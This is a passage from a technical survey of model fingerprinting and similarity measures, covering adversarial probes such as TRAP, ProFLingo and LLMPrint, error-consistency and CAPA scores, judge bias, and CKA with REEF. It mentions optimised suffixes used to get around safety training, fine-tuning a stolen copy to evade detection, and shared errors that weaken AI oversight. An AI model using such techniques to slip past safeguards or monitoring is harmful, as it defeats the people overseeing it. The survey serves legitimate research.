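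Similar internal representations don't reliably predict whether adversarial attacks will transfer between networks. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used CKA to compare the hidden states of 20 convolutional networks and got scores between 0.32 and 0.57. They then transferred 14 kinds of attack between the networks and used four correlation measures to test whether similarity was related to attack success. No attack showed a consistent correlation across the networks. However, success varied with the target, averaging 87% against the large RegNet_X_32GF and 68% against the small SqueezeNet1_1.

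Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict success rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers. They report accuracy above 90% for some attacks. But those attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would also have done well. These success rates are also odd, because attacks succeeded only about 87% of the time on the networks they were computed for.

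### Image probes that transfer only to copies

An attacker wants adversarial examples that transfer to as many models as possible, but a fingerprint needs examples that transfer only to modified copies of the source model. It is hard to find examples that transfer to all of these copies and to no other models, because an example that still works after the source model is modified is also more likely to work on an independent model.

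Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off with "characteristic examples". To make each one, they started from an image of random pixels and used the gradient to change it until the source model confidently gave it a chosen label, such as "strawberry". The result still looks like noise. Their uniqueness score is the percentage of probes that a copy gives the chosen label, minus the percentage that an unrelated model gives that label.

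The source model was VGG-16, an image classifier, and the unrelated model was VGG-19, which has a similar architecture. Wang and colleagues made the copies by pruning VGG-16, which deleted a share of its weights and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. They added random noise to the source's weights while optimising the probes to make them more durable. They also filtered out broad patterns of light and dark, which affect many classifiers alike, to make the probes less likely to transfer.

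| Type of probe | Works on copy with 40% pruned | Works on copy with 80% pruned | Works on VGG-19 | Uniqueness at 40% | Uniqueness at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60% | 25% | 47% | +13 | −22 |
| With weight noise | 90% | 60% | 60% | +30 | 0 |
| With weight noise and filter | 89% | 56% | 24% | +65 | +32 |

The basic probes worked on the unrelated model more often than on the heavily pruned copy, so using them would have identified the wrong model as the copy. Weight noise helps only in moderate amounts. With seven times as much noise, 98% of the filtered probes also worked on VGG-19, presumably because the optimisation had produced inputs that many networks would label as strawberries.

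*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different kind of copying, in which a thief trains a new model on the victim model's outputs. Ordinary adversarial examples describe the decision boundary only near particular images, and the boundary may shift there during copying. A universal perturbation is a single pattern v, with length below a limit ξ, that changes the model's label for almost any image x. Formally, f(x + v) differs from f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ.

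The fingerprint is the list of outputs f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v), where f is the suspect model and v is a perturbation computed from the victim model. If the suspect has inherited the victim's decision boundary, adding v should sharply reduce its confidence in its original answers. Peng and colleagues also had to rule out models trained independently on the same data, so they trained another network to distinguish the fingerprints of these models from those of stolen ones. They report over 99.99% confidence from 20 fingerprints. To train this network, the owner has to produce examples of both kinds of model in advance. A match would also show that the suspect imitates the victim, rather than that the two share a lineage.

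Unmodified photographs need none of this optimisation, and they give the model's operator less reason to suspect a test. In *FBI*, Maho and colleagues record every known model's answers to a collection of ordinary images. A greedy algorithm then picks the image that should eliminate the most candidates, sends it to the unknown model, discards every candidate whose recorded answer differs, and repeats. If each answer left only a tenth of the candidates, three images would single out one model in 1,000. The method works because good ImageNet classifiers still get 15% to 30% of images wrong, and their errors differ. If someone has modified the unknown model, its answers may not match any candidate's exactly, so for this case they measure the statistical dependence between its answers and each candidate's.

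### Optimised nonsense for language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount the way they can slightly brighten a pixel. Algorithms for text instead use the gradient to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss, try a sample of them, keep the best and repeat. Attackers use the same technique to get around safety training, and the resulting strings sometimes work on several models.

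*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) combines this search with the request for a random number. The prompt asks for a random string of, for example, three digits and ends with a nonsense suffix optimised to make the source model answer 314. The suffix should not affect an unrelated model's answer. If that model picked uniformly at random, it would answer 314 once in 1,000 tries, but models produce some numbers more often than others, so some targets are riskier. Gubri and colleagues report that TRAP recognised the source model from one answer over 95% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. It also worked after minor changes to the model, but they note in their code repository that some system prompts defeat it.

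*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a nonsense prefix before an easy question and optimises it to produce a particular false answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. Each prefix consists of 32 word fragments and excludes the key word of the target answer, because a prefix that simply repeated the false claim might mislead any model. The method optimises each prefix for two message formats at once, since the suspect model's format is unknown.

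They made 50 such prompts for Llama-2-7b and counted how many still produced the false answer in other models.

| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7b | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | Fine-tuned | 58% |
| Meditron-7B | Fine-tuned | 46% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Fine-tuned by Meta | 14% |
| Code Llama | Fine-tuned by Meta | 12% |
| Llama-2-13b | Separately trained by Meta | 10% |
| Eight unrelated models | None | 0–4% |

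Most descendants are easy to recognise, but Code Llama is barely distinguishable from Llama-2-13b, which has the same developer but different weights. Mistral-7B-v0.2 is not a fine-tuned copy of version 0.1, but the corresponding prompts for version 0.1 worked better on it (70%) than on any real descendant of version 0.1 (at most 32%). A high score can therefore reflect either lineage or similar training.

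The success rate also fell quickly at first when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b themselves, from 100% to 72% after only 40 training examples. It then declined more slowly, with a low of 24% over 240,000 examples, still well above the rate for unrelated models. A low success rate indicates heavy retraining but not its purpose. The chat model and Code Llama have almost the same rate, although Meta trained one for safe conversation and the other for programming.

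### Token preferences near the boundary

A prompt that forces a whole answer needs a strong effect, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, use many weak effects instead. Their method, LLMPrint, starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and a pair of tokens. It then optimises a suffix so that the source model gives one token, w⁺, a slightly higher probability than the other, w⁻. If their logits are z⁺ and z⁻, the suffix minimises

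−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σ exp(z_k) − z⁺),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and the sum runs over all other tokens. The opening term rewards a preference for w⁺, and the α term keeps that preference small. If α is 0.4, for example, these two terms together are lowest when w⁺ has 60% of the pair's combined probability. The β term keeps other tokens from crowding out the pair.

A small preference places the prompt near the boundary between two answers, where unrelated models are likely to differ. Each prompt gives one bit, which shows whether the suspect prefers the same token as the source. The investigator calculates the share of matching bits over about 300 prompts and compares it with the threshold μ + zσ. Here μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of that share for unrelated models, and z sets the strictness. If unrelated models matched on 55% of bits on average,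 with a standard deviation of 3 points, a z of 3 would put the threshold at 64%.

Hu and colleagues tested 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised models derived from five base models. Using text output alone, LLMPrint detected 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned copies and 81% to 98% of the quantised ones, depending on the base model. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. The fine-tuned copies it missed had often lost much of their general ability. The missed copies of Mistral-7B, for example, did about 20% worse than the original on standard benchmarks. The next table compares the methods on copies of Llama-3-8B.

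| Method | Fine-tuned copies detected | False positives | Quantised copies detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TRAP | 60% | 50% | 79% | 59% |
| LLMmap | 79% | 8% | 33% | 56% |
| LLMPrint | 94% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

TRAP's false-positive rate here is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% in the original study, because an unrelated model should rarely output the target number by chance. The two studies may have used different rules for what counts as a match.

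Hu and colleagues also argue that plain random prompts don't work well as fingerprints after a model has been fine-tuned or quantised, but they didn't include any in the comparison. They left out an earlier method that checks agreement over a large pool of randomly sampled prompts, along with others that they considered unsuitable or couldn't reliably reproduce. Optimised prompts plausibly do better than random ones, since most random prompts will be far from any useful boundary, but these experiments don't measure the difference.

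### Estimating the gradient from answers

TRAP, ProFLingo and LLMPrint all need the source model's weights. ZeroPrint, the derivative-based method that Shao and colleagues developed, needs only answers from both models. It takes two unfinished pieces of computer code and makes four reworded variants of each. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, and a separate program converts all prompts and answers into vectors. ZeroPrint then looks for the matrix J that best predicts how the answers change, by minimising

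Σ ‖Δy − JΔx‖² + α‖J‖²,

where Δx is the change in a prompt's vector and Δy is the change in the average answer's vector. The fingerprint is the average of the two matrices, and the similarity of two models is the correlation between their fingerprints.

With vectors of 768 numbers, J has about 590,000 entries, but the method estimates it from only four variants of each prompt. The α term makes a solution possible by setting J to zero in every direction that those variants don't cover, so the fingerprint captures only a small part of the derivative. Using 14 variants instead of four raised the AUC on LeaFBench from 0.720 to 0.778, but takes 600 queries.

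With the standard 200 queries, ZeroPrint barely outperformed TRAP, which had an AUC of 0.712 with a margin of error of 0.027. The difference was clearer at a false-positive rate of 1%, where ZeroPrint detected 37% of descendants and TRAP detected 23%. A method that uses hidden states detected 63%.

| Method | Access to source model | Preparation | Queries to suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | Weights | About 75 GPU-hours for 50 prompts | 50 |
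| LLMPrint | Weights | About 60 GPU-hours for 300 prompts | 300 with token probabilities, 30,000 without |
| ZeroPrint | Answers only | No optimisation | 200 |

The GPU-hours come from different processors, so they are only roughly comparable. An owner spends them once, but LLMPrint needs 30,000 queries for every suspect model that returns only text, because estimating each preference takes 100 answers. Bruckner's one-word requests needed at most 1,200 answers per model and no optimisation, although that study did not set out to recognise fine-tuned copies.

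Optimised prompts may also need replacing once they become public. Hu and colleagues found that someone who knew LLMPrint's exact prompts and token pairs could fine-tune a copy to escape detection completely, while someone who knew only the general method could hide almost none of the copies. A filter that rejects improbable text, which a provider might use to block nonsense inputs, still let 81% of the prompts through, and these were enough to detect 92% of the fine-tuned copies from text alone.

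## Measuring how alike two models behave

Transfer scores compare two models on inputs computed to fool one of them. A simpler method is to give both models the same ordinary inputs and compare their answers, which requires only black-box access.

Raw agreement is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer, and disagreement is the remaining share. Neither requires knowing the correct answers, but the models' accuracy limits how much they can disagree. If two classifiers each misclassify 10% of a set of photographs, they can disagree on at most 20% of the set. Klabunde and colleagues describe an error-corrected version that divides disagreement by one model's error rate. If the models report probabilities, an investigator can instead average the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their output distributions over all the inputs. This measure also reflects differences in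 confidence, but it tends to shrink as both models become more accurate.

### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to separate shared mistakes from shared accuracy. The observed agreement c_obs is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and err independently, the expected agreement is

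c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and are right or wrong together on 91% of inputs. By chance, this would happen on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs, so κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of results that one model would have to copy from the other to produce this much agreement. Here, copying half the results and getting the rest right independently 90% of the time would give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 91%.

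This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. A model that is 90% accurate and one that is 60% accurate can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70% of inputs. Chance alone would give 58%, so κ can't exceed 0.29. A low κ may therefore only mean that one model is more accurate. The estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs.

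The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, applied to whether each answer is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of language models as judges, applies kappa to the judges' verdicts because raw agreement depends on how common each verdict is.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers work like human vision. On silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with misleading textures, the errors of 16 convolutional networks were more consistent with each other than people's errors were. On two of these three kinds of picture, consistency between the networks and people was close to zero. The researchers treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy, because different algorithms can produce the same output, as Quicksort and Mergesort do when they sort a list.

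### What the correction does on noise

Error consistency doesn't apply to noise, because noise has no correct answer. If every answer were counted as wrong, observed and expected agreement would both be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero. An investigator can instead apply Cohen's kappa to the labels themselves. Expected agreement is then the chance that the two models would give the same label if each kept its own label frequencies but they answered independently.

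Suppose that two classifiers each label 95% of noise images "jellyfish" and the other 5% "curtain". If their labels were independent, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images. If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is only (0.93 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.26. In a batch of 1,000 images, each model would answer "curtain" 50 times, and both would give that answer on 15 images, compared with two or three by chance. The difference is clearly more than chance, but it depends on a handful of images, and a batch of 100 would provide almost no evidence of it.

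The correction also discards information that a fingerprint might use. Suppose a third classifier labels 95% of the noise "curtain" and 5% "jellyfish". If the models label each image independently of one another, kappa is zero for every pair, even though the two jellyfish models agree on 90.5% of images and a jellyfish model agrees with the curtain model on only 9.5%. Comparing the label frequencies, for example by Jensen–Shannon divergence, would capture this difference.

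How much a shared favourite label reveals about two models depends on its cause. If jellyfish were by far the most common category in the training data, the drift towards category frequencies that Kang and colleagues observed might lead many independently trained models to favour "jellyfish", and a match would suggest only that the models had similar training data. If all categories were equally common, the drift would make their probabilities nearly equal, and a small quirk of the individual model, perhaps from its random seed, could decide which label ranked first. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator needs other models trained independently on the same data.

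### Counting which mistake a model makes

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. If the correct option is A, a model that picks B and a model that picks C count as agreeing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which also uses the models' probabilities. Its observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Its expected agreement is

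p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(n − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option and n is the number of options. The final score uses the same formula as κ.

One example has two questions with two options each. The first model gives option A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, while the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second.

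- Observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, for an average of 0.61.
- Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.
- CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

Error consistency would be 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second. But CAPA is a poor test of identity. Comparing the first model with an exact copy of itself gives only 0.49, because two independent draws from the same uncertain model often differ.

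### Judges that prefer similar models

Developers often use one language model to grade another. To test whether similarity between the two affects the grades, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA between each model and each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

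The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Part of the correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, which would explain roughly 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in marks.

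Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But the judges relied only on their own knowledge, so they could have accepted a wrong answer because they made the same mistake. Shared mistakes could therefore produce the effect without any preference for a familiar style. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to computer break-ins, gave three judges from different families a detailed marking scheme, and none noticeably favoured its own family. A marking scheme may help by making judges rely less on their own knowledge. However, *SecRespond* compared results only by family and didn't measure how similar the models' errors were.

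Similarity also predicted how much a stronger model improved when Goel and colleagues trained it on a weaker model's labels. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Neither experiment changed a model's similarity while holding its ability fixed, so neither proves that similarity was the cause.

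### Shared mistakes among better models

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. The average rose with accuracy, so the more accurate models shared more mistakes than their accuracy alone would produce. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

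*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same relationship in other data. It also reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The developers had not announced any connection between the two models. Such a match is a reason to suspect a common origin, but it doesn't establish one.

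A weakness of CAPA is its assumption that an independent model spreads its wrong answers evenly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) argues that models favor certain positions in a list of options, and it calculates chance agreement with each model's preferences preserved. Its test has only 46 questions, too few to show how much these preferences matter. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. If 70% of wrong answers went to one option and 15% to each of two others, two unrelated models that were both wrong would choose the same answer 53.5% of the time, rather than the 33% under CAPA's assumption.

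When one model checks another's work, the cause of a shared mistake may not matter, because the second model misses it either way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

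Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each have a 30% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 20% reduces shared errors to 9.8%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using linear classifiers that read truth judgements from the models' hidden states. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different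 type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Models that give mostly the same answers

Models can also converge on the same answer when no answer is wrong. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of all answers. Even when models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers but 36% of people's first responses.

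Models that avoid the favourite often choose the same alternative. When the condiment wasn't ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. After adjusting for how often each model avoids the favourite and how unusual its alternatives tend to be, Parikh found no pair among the 5,460 that shared significantly more rare answers than expected. When he pooled the members of each family, he did find more sharing than expected. The test detects only unusually similar pairs, so this result doesn't mean that the models are indistinguishable.

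The method in *Forty Questions* identifies models by their consistent departures from the usual answers. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while most models named cheddar. Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers, so an answer with a 95% share scores 0.07 bits and one with a 1% share scores 6.6 bits.

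A model's less common answers also help identify it. When *Forty Questions* counted only matches with each model's most common answers, 40 answers identified the right model 76% of the time, compared with 92% when it used the full likelihood score.

Similarity in these answers is a poor guide to lineage. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Settings also affect the answers. Turning reasoning off in 25 models that allow it raised average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, so their answers became less conventional with no change to the models' weights.

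### From probes to tasks

Neither the census nor *Forty Questions* measures how similarly the models perform tasks, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on benchmark questions. So these results don't show whether two models that name the same trees, or give noise the same label, also make the same mistakes in medicine or programming.

The closest evidence comes from adversarial images, which are synthetic but not meaningless. Hwang and colleagues devised a transfer score that was only weakly related to how much two classifiers gain from averaging their outputs on a real task.

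Training might make models more alike in both the answers they choose and the mistakes they make. When Parikh examined saved stages of an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning on example answers raised the share of its answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%, and later training changed little. In Goel and colleagues' data, instruction-tuned models also showed the stronger trend towards shared mistakes, so the same stage of training could contribute to both kinds of similarity. There is less reason to expect models that respond alike to noise to behave alike on real data, because part of a model's response to noise can come from weights that have no effect on real data.

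A direct test would score how alike every pair of models is on both kinds of input and check whether the scores rise together. It would have to control for accuracy and exclude closely related models, because either could create a correlation even if the probes revealed nothing about unrelated models. The pairs also aren't independent, since each of 105 models appears in 104 of them. To check whether a correlation could be due to chance, the researchers would need to shuffle the models' names in one set of scores and recalculate the correlation, many times over.

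## Comparing internal representations, and how the result depends on the inputs

An investigator with white-box access can compare two models' hidden states as well as their answers. The investigator usually sends both models the same probes, records the hidden states at one layer of each, and calculates a score for how similar the two sets are. Researchers call a layer's hidden states for a set of inputs the layer's representation of those inputs.

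### Why neurons have no common numbering

Each number in a hidden state is the activation of one neuron. Comparing neuron 1 in two models makes sense only if it represents the same thing in both, which is unlikely if they started from different seeds. Suppose one model stores the brightness b and sharpness s of an image as (b, s), another as (s, b), and a third as (0.6b + 0.8s, 0.8b − 0.6s). All three hold the same information, and the weights in the next layer can compensate for the difference.

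A useful measure therefore has to ignore some transformations of the hidden states. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups that a measure might ignore, from reordering the neurons to any combination of shifting, rotating and stretching. Ignoring too many is also a mistake. One reason to ignore every invertible linear transformation is that the next layer could undo it, even if it stretches some directions more than others. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a measure fails when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If the hidden states are linearly independent, some linear transformation turns them into any other such set, so every pair of models gets the same score.

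Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not uneven stretching, partly because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Which differences to ignore is partly a matter of judgement. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) instead compares which inputs are nearest neighbours in each model, and does not present this as the only correct choice.

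### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models relate the same inputs to one another, so it doesn't require matching their neurons. Let X be a table of the first model's activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second model. The two tables can have different numbers of columns. The investigator first centres both tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries.

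The entry in row i and column j of XXᵀ is the dot product of the first model's hidden states for inputs i and j, which measures how similarly the model represents them. Rotating the hidden states doesn't change any of these dot products. YYᵀ contains the corresponding dot products for the second model. Both matrices are n × n, so the investigator can multiply matching entries and add up the results. The sum equals ‖YᵀX‖_F², where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

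This sum grows with the scale of the activations. Dividing it by the norms of the two tables removes the scale, and since XXᵀ has the same norm as XᵀX, the result is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other. The denominator must use the norms of XᵀX and YᵀY, because with the squared norms of X and Y instead, a model whose hidden states vary in more than one direction would score below 1 when compared with itself.

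Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to neural network research. To test it, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their initialisation, then matched each layer in one network to the most similar layer in another. A measure that works should match layers at the same position. CKA did this 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation, the main earlier approach. The advantage was specific to these networks, since all the measures did reasonably well on transformers.

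### The same two models on different probes

A CKA score depends on the probes as well as the two models. Suppose one model has a single feature equal to x₁ and another has a single feature equal to x₁ + x₂. With one column in each table, CKA is the squared correlation between the features. On data where x₂ is always zero, the features are identical and CKA is 1. On noise where x₁ and x₂ vary independently with variance 1, the features' covariance is 1 and their variances are 1 and 2, so CKA is 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5. If the second feature is x₁ + 3x₂ instead, its variance on noise is 10 and CKA is 0.1.

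Real data usually lie between these extremes. If x₂ has a hundredth of the variance of x₁, the features x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ have a CKA of 1/(1 + 9 × 0.01), or 0.92. Weights that training never changed can also make the result depend on the inputs. Two linear models with weights (1, 2, 0.7) and (1, 2, −0.5) give the same outputs on their training data, where the third coordinate is zero, but their outputs on noise have a CKA of 0.75.

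Changing the probes also affects comparisons of real networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports CKA scores for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs that scored relatively high on one dataset tended to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.76, which leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained. Results on medical images and aircraft photographs were especially different from those on the other datasets. Models trained without labels had the most consistent scores.

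*Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) scores each input separately. The score is the cosine similarity between that input's rows in the two models' tables of dot products. For image classifiers that differed only in their seed, overall similarity was high, but about 710 of 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The classifiers also disagreed most on those images. When Kolling and colleagues altered 10% of the test images so that they no longer resembled the training data, those images scored lower than the rest.

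This experiment is the closest of these to a test with noise, and its result fits the idea that models from different seeds diverge on unfamiliar inputs. But the other 90% of the images were ordinary, so the scores measure how each network places an altered image among ordinary ones. Centring would matter more on a batch of pure noise. It subtracts the shared direction that makes an untrained transformer favour one token, so CKA would leave out that preference and compare only the variation around it.

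### Dominant directions and outliers

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has a second direction with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other model. Their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though half of each model's dimensions have no counterpart in the other. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) confirms this weakness in real networks, where CKA failed to detect changes outside the ten directions with the highest variance. CKA on real data is therefore likely to miss any traces of the initialisation that remain in low-variance directions.

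A single unusual input can dominate the score in the same way. Suppose two features match exactly on 99 inputs, with mean 0 and variance 1, but on the hundredth input the first feature is 0 and the second is 100. CKA is then 0.01. If the features are instead uncorrelated on the 99 inputs, with the same mean and variance, but both equal 100 on the hundredth, CKA is 0.98.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving some of the hidden states far enough from the rest can greatly reduce CKA. They also took a classifier's hidden states for 10,000 photographs and shifted those for one category in a direction that kept the categories separate. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one photograph's hidden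 state also produced a low score, but it had to move much further.

### More features than inputs

CKA can also be high for purely statistical reasons. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared tables of independent random numbers, for which the score should be zero. With n inputs and p features in each table, an approximation that they quote gives an expected score of

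p / (p + n + 1).

This is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs and 100 features, but 0.95 for 200 inputs and 4,096 features. The score is inflated because each input's dot product with itself is always positive and becomes large when there are many features. These values lie on the diagonals of both models' tables, so the tables look alike even if the other entries are unrelated. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this, and in tests by Murphy and colleagues it stayed near zero however many features they added.

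They also compared image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity. Standard CKA remained high after they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture, while debiased CKA fell to zero. With the correct pairing, debiased CKA showed a small similarity for brain scans but none for magnetic recordings, although standard CKA had indicated similarity for both.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns shuffling into a general correction for inflated similarity scores. It repeatedly shuffles the inputs of one model, recalculates the similarity each time, and sets the original score to zero unless it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. Scores are also inflated when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score, as they often do. Two 32-layer models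 have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the highest score can be large by chance. The correction accounts for this by searching for the best pair again after each shuffle.

Earlier research reported that larger models represent the world more similarly, even when some learn from images and others from text. After the correction, most of this trend disappeared from CKA and similar measures, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. Chance affects that measure much less, because with k neighbours and n inputs the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of features.

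An investigator can easily fix a shortage of inputs by generating more random probes. But passing a shuffle test shows only that two models' hidden states are related in some way. Any two competent models would probably pass on ordinary text, so a claim about lineage needs a stricter comparison with models known to have separate origins.

### Similar scores for different networks

Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained normally with one trained to memorise random labels and one left untrained. The early layers of the three networks had fairly high CKA scores, although their filters (the small patterns of weights they apply to an image) looked completely different. An investigator relying on these scores might conclude that the networks had learned equally useful features. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so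 the result evidently depends on the architecture and layer.

Researchers can also change CKA scores deliberately. Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier to change the similarities between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They made all the layers look alike, or arranged the scores so that a heat map of them formed a picture of a Christmas tree or a goblin. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. These scores compare layers within one network rather than separate models, but they show that networks with nearly the same performance can have very different patterns of CKA scores.

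### REEF and the descendants of Llama 2

Model owners can use CKA to recognise copies of their models. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first tried a simpler method, training a classifier to distinguish true from false answers using the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. The classifier was about 80% accurate on the hidden states of fine-tuned copies but about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on those of unrelated models. Fine-tuned copies evidently keep much of the original's order of neurons. But a thief could stop the classifier from working by reordering the neurons or deleting some of them.

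CKA avoids both problems. REEF sends the suspect model and the original 200 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people are prone to answer falsely, and calculates CKA at layer 18. Descendants of Llama-2-7B averaged 0.997, and unrelated models averaged 0.222. The next table shows the scores after fine-tuning, alongside those from ICS, which compares combinations of weights, and from a method that compares the models' logits.

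| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning tokens | REEF | ICS | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.995 | 0.255 | 0.783 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.996 | 0.226 | 0.637 |

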